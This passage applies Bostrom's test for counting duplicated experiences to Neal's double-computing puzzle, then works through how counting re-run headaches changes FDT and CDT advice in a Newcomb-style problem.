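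Bostrom's test helps with Neal's puzzle about a computer that performs every operation twice to catch hardware errors. If the duplicate signals merge after each step, neither half can carry on a computation by itself, and Bostrom would count one experience. If the halves stay separate for long enough, he would count two. A second re-run on another machine therefore counts as a second experience. A second replay counts only if the replay would be conscious on its own, so the test does not settle the dispute over replays.

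The count affects the agent's decision if something it cares about happens in each run. Suppose the technicians re-run the procedure K times after filling the box, and every run that ends in "one box", including today's, involves a brief headache. The agent would pay $10 to prevent a headache in any of these runs. If each headache counts separately, one-boxing gains $999,000 but costs $10 × (K + 2), so FDT recommends it only while K + 2 is below 99,900. CDT with equal credence has the same threshold, because the average gain is $999,000 / (K + 2) − $10. If identical headaches count once, they cost $10 in total, and an FDT agent should take one box however large K is.
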